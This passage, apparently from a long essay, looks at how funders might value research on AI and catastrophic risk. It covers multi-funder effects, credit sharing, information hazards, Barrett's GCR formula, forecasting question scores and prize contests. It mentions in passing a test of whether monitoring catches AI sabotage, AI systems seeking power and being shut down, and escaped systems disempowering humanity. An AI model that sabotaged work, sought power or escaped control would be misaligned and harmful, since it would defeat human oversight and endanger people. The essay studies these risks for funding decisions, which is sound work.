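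The result depends heavily on whether the funder would cut the programme after a bad result. If it would only add money after a good one, the gain would fall to $1.4 million, slightly less than the cost. Long grants make cuts harder. Coefficient's staff recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. Such grants let organisations hire and plan, but if a finding arrives after six months, the funder can't redirect money it has already promised. To use the finding, it would have to keep some money back or make later payments conditional.

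People may also disagree about whether a given result should raise or lower funding. If monitoring catches nearly all the sabotage, one grantmaker may want to expand it, while another may think the problem needs less research. If monitoring catches very little, the second grantmaker may want to spend more on improving it. GiveWell has less of this problem, because a programme that fails to raise vaccination rates is a worse thing to buy. Campos and Schiff argue in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that funders in this field have to rely on indirect indicators of success, which often depend on their wider views about what reduces risk. A written rule would at least reveal such a disagreement before the funder pays for the test.

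The rule works less well for exploratory research, whose most useful result may be something nobody thought to list. Some grantmakers also object to formal criteria in general, as discussed later. A funder can allow for surprises by treating the rule as a default and recording its reasons for any exception. For the monitoring test, the funder would still need to specify who can move the $15 million and when, because after two years the result may no longer apply to the models in use.

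## How should research that reaches many funders be counted?

A health agency can multiply a trial's value per patient by the number of patients, as in the SWiM study, because its one decision applies to all of them. A public finding about AI risk can inform many separate decisions. If the team running the $1 million monitoring test published its results, other foundations might move money, an AI company might change how it supervises its agents, and a government might rewrite a rule. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) lists seven grantmakers that work on AI or pandemic risk, including Coefficient Giving, the Navigation Fund and Sentinel Bio. Their budgets and views differ, so an analyst can't calculate the total gain by multiplying one funder's gain by seven.

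### A model with one funder

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, published a model for valuing research that changes what a funder supports. It measures benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For scale, Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* counts a death from tuberculosis as 27 DALYs. The table gives the inputs for one of the model's global health examples.

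| Input | Figure |
|---|---|
| Money the report could redirect | $1 million a year |
| Chance of finding a funder to work with | 95% |
| Chance that the report recommends a change | 90% |
| Chance that the funder then makes the change | 30% |
| Cost of averting one DALY through the funder's current grants | $1,000 |
| Cost of averting one DALY through the recommended grants | $100 |
| Chance that the recommendation points in the right direction | 99% |
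| Years of credit | 1 |
| Cost of the research project | $115,000 |

Rethink Priorities combines the 90% and the 30% into a 27% chance of an update. It doesn't list the 95% for this example, but its published totals imply it. The expected amount moved is $1 million × 0.95 × 0.27, or $256,500. That money would avert about 257 DALYs at $1,000 each or 2,565 at $100 each, so moving it gains 2,308. Allowing for a 1% chance that the change does harm instead of good lowers the gain to 2,262. Dividing $115,000 by 2,262 gives about $50 per DALY.

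Rethink Priorities estimates that the charities GiveWell recommends avert a DALY for $50 to $100. On these figures, a report that influenced one funder for one year would be as good as the best direct work. A second health example, in which a funder moves from $20,000 per DALY to $250, gives a result of $89 per DALY. However, it uses a project cost of $88,000, while its staffing figures imply the same $115,000 as before. Using $115,000 raises the result to about $114, slightly worse than the charities.

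Rethink Priorities acknowledges that two of the inputs are little more than guesses. Years of credit measure how much sooner a funder changed course than it otherwise would have. Most reports might bring a change forward by a year or two, and a few by 10 or 20 years, so the average depends on those few. If nine reports in ten get one year of credit and the tenth gets 15, the average is 2.4 years, and the cost falls to $21 per DALY.

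The chance that the funder makes the change is just as uncertain. It is 30% here and 99% in one of the animal welfare examples. A funder convinced by a report may still be unable to act on it, or may find switching expensive because of exit grants and staff changes. Halving the 30% chance doubles the cost to about $100 per DALY, and halving the years of credit as well raises it to about $200.

An AI safety analyst would have to replace the DALYs with relative values and would still have to make both guesses. The model also assumes a single actor, so that no donor's choice affects another's, an assumption Rethink Priorities says is false.

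### Three funders instead of one

Suppose a finding has a 10% chance of persuading each of three funders, with budgets of $50 million, $20 million and $5 million, to move all its money to a better project. Each $1 million moved adds one unit of value up to $50 million, and half a unit beyond that, because the project runs out of strong opportunities.

| | Funders move independently | Funders move together |
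|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one moves | 27.1% | 10% |
| Expected money moved | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Expected value | 7.4 units | 6.25 units |
| Chance that at least $60 million moves | 1% | 10% |

If the funders move together, there is a 10% chance that the project receives $75 million, which is worth 50 + 0.5 × 25 = 62.5 units, so the expected value is 6.25 units. If they move independently, the project seldom receives more than $50 million, and almost every dollar counts in full. Valuing each funder separately and adding the results gives 7.5 units in both cases, which is nearly right for independent funders but 20% too high for funders who move together.

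The ranking reverses for a project that needs a minimum amount of money. A $60 million computing facility for outside safety researchers, useless if half-built, might have a 10% chance of going ahead if the funders always make the same decision and a 1% chance if they decide independently. The analyst therefore needs a probability for each combination of funders and a rough estimate of how much money the project can use.

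### Why funders might move together

Some funders rely on the same advisers. Coefficient Giving chose its current name partly to reflect its growing work with multiple donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If its staff change their minds about a line of research, that may redirect several donors' money at once.

Funders may also watch what their peers conclude. The 2023 project that brought together people concerned and sceptical about AI risk offers some indirect evidence. Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether respected alignment researchers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the group's median forecast of existential catastrophe was 6% if the researchers did and 32% if they did not. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their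 minds, and the median forecast was 1% if they did and 0.02% if they did not. The sceptics' median was 0.1% whether or not the alignment researchers changed their minds.

This could be deference. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expected their peers to change their minds only if surprising evidence appeared, but the project could not separate the two explanations. The participants were also forecasting rather than allocating budgets.

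How much agreement among funders counts as evidence depends on why they agree. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and three funders investigate it separately, each with a 75% chance of reaching the right answer. If all three conclude that it is true, the probability rises to 96%. If one investigates and the others copy, the probability is only 75%. A fourth funder who can't tell which happened may move far too much money. Deference therefore increases both the benefit of a correct finding and the damage from a mistaken one, so an analyst who counts the extra money moved by a correct finding also has to count the extra money moved by a mistaken one.

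### Funders who fill the gap

A funder can also respond to another funder's decision by doing the opposite. Suppose a finding leads one funder to move $10 million from a project that does 75 cents' worth of good per dollar to one that does a dollar's worth. The gain looks like $2.5 million. But another funder, who finds the study unconvincing, sees that the first project is short of money and gives it $6 million that would otherwise have done 90 cents' worth of good per dollar. That loses $0.9 million, so the real gain is $1.6 million. If the second funder's money would otherwise have done $1.20 worth of good per dollar, the loss would be $2.7 million, leaving a net loss of $0.2 million.

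The Center for Global Development draws a similar distinction for charities that raise money. A nonprofit that wins a $2 million government contract over three qualified rivals does not add to the money available for their shared goal, but one that persuades a rich person to donate money they would have spent on luxuries does. Likewise, research that attracts new donors to AI safety has a different effect from research that moves existing donors between projects.

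### Who gets the credit?

Suppose that moving a grant is worth 5 units and requires a study, an adviser who explains it, and an investigation by the funder's staff. If any one of these were missing, the grant would stay where it was. Each contributor can therefore correctly claim to have made a difference of 5 units, and the claims add up to 15. If each contribution costs 2 units, each looks worthwhile on its own, but together they cost 6 units and produce only 5.

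The value of research can also be undercounted. If either of two studies would have been enough to move the grant, each made no difference given the other, but the 5 units would have been lost if neither had existed.

The right figure depends on who is deciding. A donor who knows that the study and the adviser are already in place should count the full 5 units for the investigation, while a donor paying for all three should count 5 units once and decline. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides credit by averaging what each party adds over every order in which they could have joined. It shares credit fairly but is a poor guide to what to fund. It gives the three contributors 1.67 units each, which correctly adds up to 5, but it also gives the two interchangeable studies 2.5 units each. Since each study costs 2 units, that would seem to justify buying both when one would be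 enough.

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge 10% of their income to charity, takes a simpler approach. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) attributes the value of an average pledge to the organisation and its partners together. It also estimates that each dollar the organisation spent caused $6 of donations to highly effective charities, which requires judging what donors would otherwise have given.

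Judgements about counterfactual impact depend heavily on method. Rethink Priorities' *Measuring Counterfactual Impact in Effective Giving* (2026) describes a comparison of 22 organisations that promote effective giving. Among those using roughly similar surveys, about 60% of the difference in their estimates came from methodology rather than from their donors. Asking funders directly, as Animal Charity Evaluators did for *Announcing our Latest Influenced-Giving Metrics*, identifies who used a recommendation, but is less reliable for finding out what they would have done without it. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 against taking such answers literally.

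### Who pays for a public finding?

Once a finding exists, sharing it with one more reader costs almost nothing. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, therefore concluded that information should be free apart from the cost of transmitting it. But if it is free, nobody can recover the cost of producing it by selling it, so private markets will tend to produce too little. Information is also hard to sell because buyers can't judge its worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay.

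Suppose a study would be worth 2% of each funder's budget in the three-funder example, or $1 million, $400,000 and $100,000. If the study costs $1.2 million, it is worth buying because its total value is $1.5 million, but no funder would benefit enough to pay for it alone. Each would also do best if the others paid and published the results.

This problem should be milder among foundations than among companies. A company gains nothing when a rival makes better decisions, but a foundation that wants to reduce AI risk benefits, by its own standards, when anyone else spends money more wisely. If the three funders had the same aims and beliefs, the largest would value the study at the full $1.5 million and could sensibly pay for all of it. Each might still wait for another to pay, hoping to keep its own money for grants. The largest funder may also disagree with the others about which grants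 are better. It would then value their changes of mind less than they do, or even count them as a loss.

Foundations can avoid Arrow's conflict between paying researchers and keeping results free by paying in advance and charging readers nothing. But like other buyers of information, they still struggle to judge what a result is worth before they see it. Arrow suggests that buyers might rely on the average value of similar information in the past. Funders could estimate that average only if they kept records of what earlier studies had changed.

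Adding up what each funder would pay can also overstate a study's value. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) gives the example of a horse race that costs $100 to run, where learning which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. Several owners are each sure that their own horse will win, and each expects to make $90 by betting. Two of them would therefore be willing to split the cost, even though it far exceeds the race's value to society. Concerned and sceptical funders could make the same mistake if each expected a study to prove them right and move the other side's money to their side. Their valuations can't both be correct, so the sum does not measure what the study is worth.

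### When publication leaves a group worse off

A lone decision-maker with a single prior never expects to lose from free information, since they can ignore it. Members of a group may expect to lose from it, because none of them can stop the others from acting on it.

Hirshleifer showed that a community of people who dislike risk might pay to keep information secret. Suppose one farmer's crop grows only in a wet year and another's only in a dry year. A harvest is worth 100, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. If the farmers agree in advance to share whatever grows, each is certain of 50. If a forecaster announces the weather before they sign, the farmer with the good year ahead has no reason to share, so one ends up with 100 and the other with nothing. Since both dislike risk, they would have preferred the forecaster to wait until they had signed.

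The forecast could still be useful if it came early enough for the farmers to plant something else. Hirshleifer finds that public information has social value when it redirects production, but that this gain has to be weighed against the added risk.

Two governments that don't know which of them will lead in AI may be in the same position as the farmers. Each might agree to share the benefits or accept common limits as protection against coming second. A public evaluation that identified the leader would weaken that government's reason to sign such an agreement. The evaluation could do much less damage after both had signed, provided the agreement held, so its value depends partly on when it is published.

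Competition can also make information harmful. Suppose two AI developers can each stay cautious or speed up by using a new training method, which has a 50% chance of working. The table gives their payoffs.

| What the developers do | If the method works | If the method does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay cautious | 10 each | 10 each |
| One speeds up | 13 for the faster one, 2 for the other | 3 for the faster one, 10 for the other |
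| Both speed up | 5 each | 3 each |

Without more information, a developer whose rival stays cautious expects (13 + 3) / 2 = 8 from speeding up, which is less than the 10 it gets from staying cautious. If its rival speeds up, it expects 4 from speeding up too and 6 from staying cautious. Both developers therefore stay cautious and get 10.

Now suppose a safety group tests the method and publishes the result. If the method works, each developer does better by speeding up, regardless of what the other does, so both speed up and get 5. If it doesn't work, both stay cautious and get 10. On average each developer gets 7.5, a quarter less than before, even though the information was true, free and available to both.

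Publication may still be worthwhile if the test also improves safety. If a positive result helped the developers fix a dangerous flaw, the fix would have to be worth at least 5 units to each of them to make up for the race. The safety group couldn't avoid the problem by announcing only failures, because developers who knew about the test would take silence as a sign that the method worked.

The example leaves out everyone else who would suffer from an accident, and its numbers are invented to show the mechanism, so it can't show how often safety research has this effect. But researchers have long taken the possibility seriously. Experts consulted for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) gave high scores to questions about information hazards (harms that true information can cause) and about how to share AI forecasts safely. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020)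 cautions that exchanging more information and commitments in AI governance won't necessarily make it safer. It also gives a reason to favour collaboration: a committee drawn from different institutions is less likely than a single institution to take reckless risks.

Several groups may each be able to publish the same research. If five groups hold the same dangerous result, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release it. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* observes that sufficiently rational people can manage the curse without communicating, much as careful bidders bid less because auction winners have often overestimated the prize. A group could ask whether it would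 still want to publish if it knew the other four had decided against it.

### Does wide reach make research more valuable?

Public research is worth more than one funder's calculation shows, because that calculation leaves out everyone else who might use the result. In the three-funder example with independent moves, the largest funder's own decision accounts for 5 of the 7.4 units and the smallest funder's for half a unit. If the smallest counted only its own grants, it would undervalue the study by a factor of about 15.

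Rethink Priorities' health example supports the same conclusion. About $45,000 of the $115,000 project cost is staff time spent finding a funder, which doesn't have to be repeated for each extra reader of a published report. Suppose ten more funders, each with $1 million to redirect, find the report on their own and are only a tenth as likely to act on it as the original funder. Together they would avert about another 2,380 DALYs, which would halve the cost to about $25 per DALY. This assumes that the recommended programme can use the extra money equally well and that none of the ten would soon have made the change anyway.

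GiveWell added 20% to the value of its eyeglasses trial to account for other users. In AI safety, the right addition depends on which funder is doing the calculation. Coefficient Giving expects to give more than half of the total from the seven funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, so its own calculation may already include most of a finding's value to philanthropy. A small funder would need to add far more than 20%.

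Developers and governments could matter more than all the foundations. If the study in the three-funder example also had a 2% chance of leading a developer to adopt a safer method, and that change were worth 300 units, this would add 6 units to the study's value and nearly double the total. The case for a large addition is strong in principle, but its size is mostly guesswork because the 300 depends on the missing estimate of how much safer practice reduces the risk of catastrophe.

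The possible harm also comes mainly from developers. Compared with showing the result only to the largest funder, publication adds 2.4 units from the other two funders and 6 from the developer. A 5% chance of provoking a race that does 168 units of harm would cancel this 8.4-unit gain. The largest funder could get the 2.4 units at little risk by sending the result privately to the other two, and might get some of the 6 by briefing developers' safety teams. The result may not stay private, because, as Arrow pointed out, using information productively reveals at least part of it, and employees take what they know to their next employer.

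## What have analysts estimated for catastrophic and AI risk?

In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) calculated the value of learning more about asteroids, comets and nuclear war before spending money to protect against them. GCR stands for global catastrophic risk, the risk of events that could seriously harm or destroy civilisation worldwide. An AI safety funder could use Barrett's formula, but the worked example doesn't include AI. The AI projects covered here mostly measured how much new information would change people's beliefs, rather than what they would do differently.

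### Leaving out the price of a catastrophe

Published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett therefore left this value out and compared protective measures by how much each reduces the yearly probability of catastrophe per dollar spent.

Suppose the best measure on current evidence costs c_b and lowers the yearly probability by r_b, while the best measure after research costs c_a and lowers it by r_a. The most that the research can be worth, w, is the sum at which both plans buy the same reduction per dollar:

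r_b / c_b = r_a / (c_a + w)

Solving for w and averaging over everything that might be true gives Barrett's formula:

w = E[c_b × (r_a / r_b) − c_a]

If every catastrophe counts as equally bad, the harm from a catastrophe would multiply both sides of the first equation and so cancel out.

For example, measure A costs $100 million and is certain to lower the yearly risk by 10 in a billion. Measure B costs $60 million and is equally likely to lower it by 9 in a billion or by 1. B's average reduction of 5 in a billion is worse value per dollar than A's 10, so the funder would choose A. If research showed that B achieves 9, the funder would switch, and the research would be worth $100 million × 9/10 − $60 million = $30 million. If it showed that B achieves only 1, the funder would keep A and the research would be worth nothing. Perfect information is therefore worth $15 million on average.

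Barrett applied the formula to two real proposals. One is to track asteroids and push dangerous ones off course, at $250 million a year for 30 years. The other is to store enough cheap food to feed everyone on Earth for a year, which would cost about $1.8 trillion. Tracking helps only against asteroids that telescopes can easily see. Stored food would also help people survive the impact of a dark comet or the crop failures after a nuclear war. Barrett assumed that each measure removes between 10% and 90% of every risk it addresses, with all values in that range equally likely. Barrett took the impact risks from astronomers' estimates and, for a catastrophic nuclear war, used a yearly probability between zero and 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 10,000 the most likely value.

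| Risks included | Best measure on current evidence | Chance that perfect information changes the choice | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, comets and nuclear war | Food stockpile | 20% | $2 billion |
| Asteroids and comets only | Asteroid tracking | 0.1% | $400 million |

Adding nuclear war reverses the choice of measure, which supports Barrett's view that analysts should study catastrophic risks together. But neither dollar figure is a good guide to a research budget.

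The $2 billion is the expected value of a 20% chance of gaining about $10 billion. For a gain that large, tracking must achieve about 1% of the stockpile's risk reduction for 0.4% of its cost. A funder who followed Barrett's rule would then switch to tracking and give up about 99% of the protection, which makes sense only if the $1.8 trillion saved has another good use. Barrett also suggests buying the most cost-effective measure first, then the next, until the budget runs out. If the funder could afford both measures, the information would change only the order of purchase.

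The $400 million estimate comes from about ten of Barrett's 10,000 simulations, the ones where the stockpile was better value than tracking. The average gain in those ten was around $400 billion, so a few more or fewer of them would change the estimate a lot. Barrett sets budget limits aside, so the estimate also assumes that the funder can move from a $7.5 billion programme to a $1.8 trillion one. The information would be worth nothing to a funder that had only $7.5 billion and could not buy part of a stockpile.

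Without the price, the formula also can't show whether either measure is worth buying. Tracking lowers the yearly probability of catastrophe by about three in ten million. If a catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, that reduction is worth about $12 million a year at $5,000 per life, or less than $400 million over the 30 years. A funder using that price would not spend $7.5 billion on tracking. At $10 million per life, the reduction is worth about $25 billion a year, far more than tracking costs.

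### Can research pay if the choice stays the same?

Barrett writes that research may have value even when it doesn't change the best option, if it is cheap and removes enough uncertainty. This contradicts the basic rule of VOI, and the formula doesn't support it. If the measure stays the same, so does its cost and, in any one simulation, its effect on risk. The formula then gives c_b × 1 − c_b, which is zero. Imperfect research also gives zero, because its possible results must average to the funder's current estimate.

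An analyst could mistakenly assign a positive value to research that would not change what the funder buys. Suppose a $100 million measure is equally likely to lower risk by 1 or by 3 in a billion. If the analyst drew the "before" and "after" effects separately, the four possible ratios would be 1, 1/3, 3 and 1, which average 4/3. The formula would then value the research at $33 million.

### What Barrett's method would need for AI

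Barrett lists several obstacles to using the method in practice:

- Catastrophes interact, and nobody can model all the interactions.
- The method needs a threshold above which an event counts as a catastrophe, and people set it in different places.
- Real funders have limited budgets and have to decide when to act as well as what to buy.
- No single well-funded organisation exists mainly to reduce catastrophic risk. Many bodies each control a part of the problem and have other aims.
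- The analyst needs at least a rough range for every risk and every measure before starting.

Most of these resemble the problems AI safety funders face. Barrett thinks analysts can overcome them by starting with a broad, shallow model with only rough bounds for each input, then using VOI to choose which inputs to refine.

That is sensible for asteroids, where evidence from craters and telescopes limits the range, but for AI the bounds would be very far apart. The concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, which is roughly 0.3% a year, or eight times Barrett's average for nuclear war. The sceptics' 0.12% over the same period, converted to an annual rate, is less than a twentieth of Barrett's figure. AI would either dominate the model or hardly matter in it, depending on whose estimate the analyst used.

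The model would also need measures that reduce AI risk. Barrett could assume that food removes 10% to 90% of the danger because people plainly need to eat after a crop failure. An analyst would have much less reason to assume the same range for interpretability research. Barrett mentions AI only as a possible future risk and suggests in a note that analysts could map some AI scenarios with fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of events that would lead to a disaster.

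### Measuring a change of belief

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute score questions about AI by how much the answers would change people's minds. They call this score "value of information", but it measures only changes in belief and takes no account of decisions.

The score uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For someone who moves from probability p to probability q, it is

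D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is zero if the person's probability does not change, and it grows as q moves away from p. The score for a question is the average of D over its possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. McCaslin and colleagues then divide by the highest score possible, which is what the person would expect to gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen:

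maximum = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The result is the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. Dividing by the maximum matters because someone who starts at 0.1% has much less uncertainty to remove than someone who starts at 50%.

To find good questions, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. They then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. Staff turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

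Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and the researchers used these quick answers to help choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. They also assessed ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms. Eleven concerned experts answered a few questions each.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters' average score | Concerned experts' average score |
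|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting, travelling, going online, or getting housing or work | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and, by several tests, aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
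| AI matches human intelligence (a popular platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

For the superforecasters, the 2030-deadline questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions, a statistically significant difference. The questions with later deadlines were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant.

Interviewing experts probably produces better questions, though the factor of nine is fragile. One forecaster accounts for most of the 3.55% in the table. That forecaster gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gives a score of 25%. The other seven forecasters averaged about 0.5%. Without that one answer, the factor would fall from nine to roughly six. The selection also favoured the interview questions, because they were filtered partly by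 the superforecasters' own quick scores, while the researchers chose the platform questions by popularity.

The comparison covers only participants in the adversarial collaboration who were sceptical of AI risk. The concerned experts gave the platform question about human intelligence a score 30 times as high as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters gave a very low score to the experts' top question, which the experts scored at 14.71%. Only four to six experts answered each question, so these averages could easily change in a larger study.

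People's beliefs also changed for other reasons. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in a follow-up survey in early 2024, mainly because two of the seven respondents raised theirs about fourfold. None of the 2030 questions had reached its deadline by then.

### A high score with no decision behind it

A funder who pays for whichever study has the highest belief-change score could choose badly, as the example of the two camps shows. In that example, the safety grant beats the alternative whenever the chance of serious risk is above 10%.

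The concerned camp starts at 50%. A study that is right 75% of the time would move it to 75% or 25%. Either way, D is about 0.131 out of a maximum of 0.693, so the study removes about 19% of the camp's uncertainty. That is three times the superforecasters' best score in *Conditional Trees*. But the concerned camp would make the grant after either result, so the study's EVSI is zero.

| Chance of serious risk before the study | How often the study is right | Belief-change score | EVSI |
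|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 19% | 0 |
| 10% | 75% | 15% | 4.5 units |
| 1% | 75% | 10% | 0 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.6% | 0.9 units |

The last study is hardly better than tossing a coin, but it still has some value to a funder who is undecided between the two options, because even weak evidence can settle a tie. The first study is worth nothing, even though it removes over 30 times as large a share of the uncertainty. Similarly, if the forecaster with the 25% score ran a fund that needed more than a 10% chance of extinction before changing its grants, even a "yes" would only raise their estimate to 10%, so the grants would stay the same.

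The two measures also differ because of timing. A funder can't pay today to find out whether AI will have killed a million people by 2050. It can only wait, or pay for forecasts and early evidence, which would be less informative than the answer. The highest-scoring questions for both groups have deadlines in 2050 or 2070, long after the grants a funder is now considering. A lower-scoring question with a 2030 deadline could be more useful, especially if the funder has already decided how it would respond to each answer.

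The score also leaves out why an event would change the probability of extinction. On average, the concerned experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if developers had to shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2050 than if they did not. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, because such a warning could make the world safer by frightening governments and companies into acting. If the event is only a sign of danger, a funder might respond by spending more on alignment research, but if it would also create a brief chance to pass new laws, the funder might do better to have policy proposals ready in advance.

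The measure is still useful for its original purpose of learning why people believe what they do and what would change their minds. A funder could use it to shortlist questions, but would then have to work out which answers would change a grant.

### Dividing the future into safe and dangerous worlds

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates took a health economist's approach to estimating the probability of catastrophe. In 2022 Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the chance of each of six steps towards a disaster, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. The steps, taken from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, include safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and a system that escapes control being able to disempower humanity.

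Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. Bates then simulated 5,000 possible worlds, picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. More than half of these worlds had a risk below 3%, while about 5% had a risk of at least 50%. The results are lopsided because a single low answer makes the whole product small, even if the other answers are high. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% bring the risk down to about 1.3% before counting the sixth.

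Bates's headline estimate is 1.6%, the geometric mean of the simulated risks. A funder calculating expected value should instead use the arithmetic mean. If half of all worlds have a 1% risk and half have a 30% risk, someone who doesn't know which world they are in faces a 15.5% risk, although the geometric mean is 5.5%. Bates's method leaves the arithmetic mean unchanged at 18.7%, apart from sampling error, because the simulation picks each answer independently.

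Bates acknowledges that the independent picks are also a weakness. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think that escaped systems are hard to contain, and the simulation breaks that link. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) raises a similar problem with models that treat safety as a series of layers. Grossi argues that, for someone with no reason to favour any outcome, the relationships between layers make catastrophe more likely than it first appears.

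The spread of results could still help with VOI because it suggests how much there is to learn. Bates looked for the steps that best distinguish worlds with a risk below 3% from those with a risk above 35%. The most useful step for preventing an accidental catastrophe was whether people could contain a system that tried to take over, though Bates concludes by recommending research on whether alignment is easy. Bates calls this analysis the "value of information", but it is closer to the belief-change measure because it shows which answer would best reveal the level of risk, not which would change a grant.

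Bates does mention a decision that information could change, since learning that the risk is low could save "potentially trillions of dollars" on unnecessary protective infrastructure. The essay gives no calculation, but one might look like this. Suppose a government plans to spend $1 trillion on protection that is worth $3 trillion in a high-risk world and nothing in a low-risk one, and the two are equally likely. Building now has an average net value of $0.5 trillion. Building only in the high-risk world has an average net value of $1 trillion, so EVPI is $0.5 trillion. This result assumes that the government would otherwise spend the money.

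But Bates also argues that it hardly matters whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 100%, because so many cheap and useful safety projects still lack money. If the same projects are the best use of a foundation's money at all three levels, learning which level is correct has no value for its grantmaking.

In health economics, value-of-information analysis can lead to a clear recommendation. Bates, writing online as Froolow, cites work on streptokinase, a drug given after heart attacks. Looking back at the evidence, analysts found that further research had become almost worthless well before the trials stopped, so doctors could have changed their practice five years earlier. Bates also notes that one newer method of adjusting for risk requires a cost-effectiveness threshold, and thinks effective altruism will never have one. That claim is too strong for global health, where GiveWell has a funding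 bar, but it fits AI safety grantmaking so far.

### A model that starts from the choice of grants

The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* describes a $119,670 grant for a project that started from the decision about what to fund. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, planned to model how much good extra money would do in different kinds of AI safety work and to recommend what the field should fund. Direct work on safety problems is better if human-level AI arrives soon, while theory and training have more time to produce results if it arrives late. The model would combine estimates of when AI will arrive with the diminishing returns to each kind of work and people's tendency to be better at solving problems close at hand.

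The description gives a plan but no estimates. Still, a simple version of the model shows how it could be used to value a forecast. Suppose a funder must spend its whole budget on one kind of work.

| Use of the budget | Value if AI arrives soon (60% likely) | Value if AI arrives late (40% likely) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct safety work | 100 | 20 | 68 |
| Theory and training | 30 | 90 | 54 |

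The funder would choose direct work. If it knew when AI would arrive, it would get either 100 or 90 units, an average of 96, so the EVPI is 28 units. The choice changes when the chance of an early arrival falls below 50%. A report that lowered the funder's estimate from 60% to 55% would be worth nothing because the choice would stay the same, but one that might lower it to 45% could be worth buying. Real funders can divide their budgets, which would lower the EVPI, but the model at least connects a forecast about AI to a choice between grants.

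### Paying to be persuaded

Two funders have offered prizes for arguments that would change their minds about AI. The larger offer came in September 2022 from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund published its probabilities and the changes to them that it would pay for.

| Claim | The fund's probability | Changes that would win $500,000 | Changes that would win $1.5 million |
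|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | To 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | To 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | To 30% | None |

AGI here means AI that can cheaply replace human labour, or that transforms the world about as much. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

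The fund said that better answers could change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars, and that it paid only for large changes partly because these would have clearer consequences for its work. But it did not publish what it would fund at 7% or 35%, so nobody outside the fund could calculate the value of either change.

The prize amounts were reasonable if the fund's beliefs determined its grants. If an argument redirected $300 million, a $1.5 million prize would pay for itself by making that money 0.5% more useful. A prize funder also doesn't have to estimate the chance that research will succeed, because it pays the large sums only when someone changes its mind. The fund's fixed commitment was small, at least $195,000 for the six best entries plus the time needed to read every entry.

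However, a prize for persuasion can reward a mistake. Had the fund accepted the 1.6% in Bates's contest entry, Bates would have qualified for $1.5 million, the highest prize, for moving the first probability below 3%. But the fund wanted fair betting odds, so the relevant figure was the average of 18.7%. That is above the 15% the fund started with, so the prize would have rewarded a change in the wrong direction. The fund planned to have a panel of superforecasters review some entries, but the panel could only add prizes that the fund had failed to award.

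The contest did not reach that stage because FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned. Nick Beckstead, whose probabilities the fund had used, wrote in a note added to the contest announcement that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest the next year. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) asked for essays that would influence the funder's views on one of two questions, the first of which was how likely AGI was to arrive by a set date. The contest drew 135 entries. Six shared $225,000, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). Bates's essay won $25,000. The funder gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the funder's view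 of AI.

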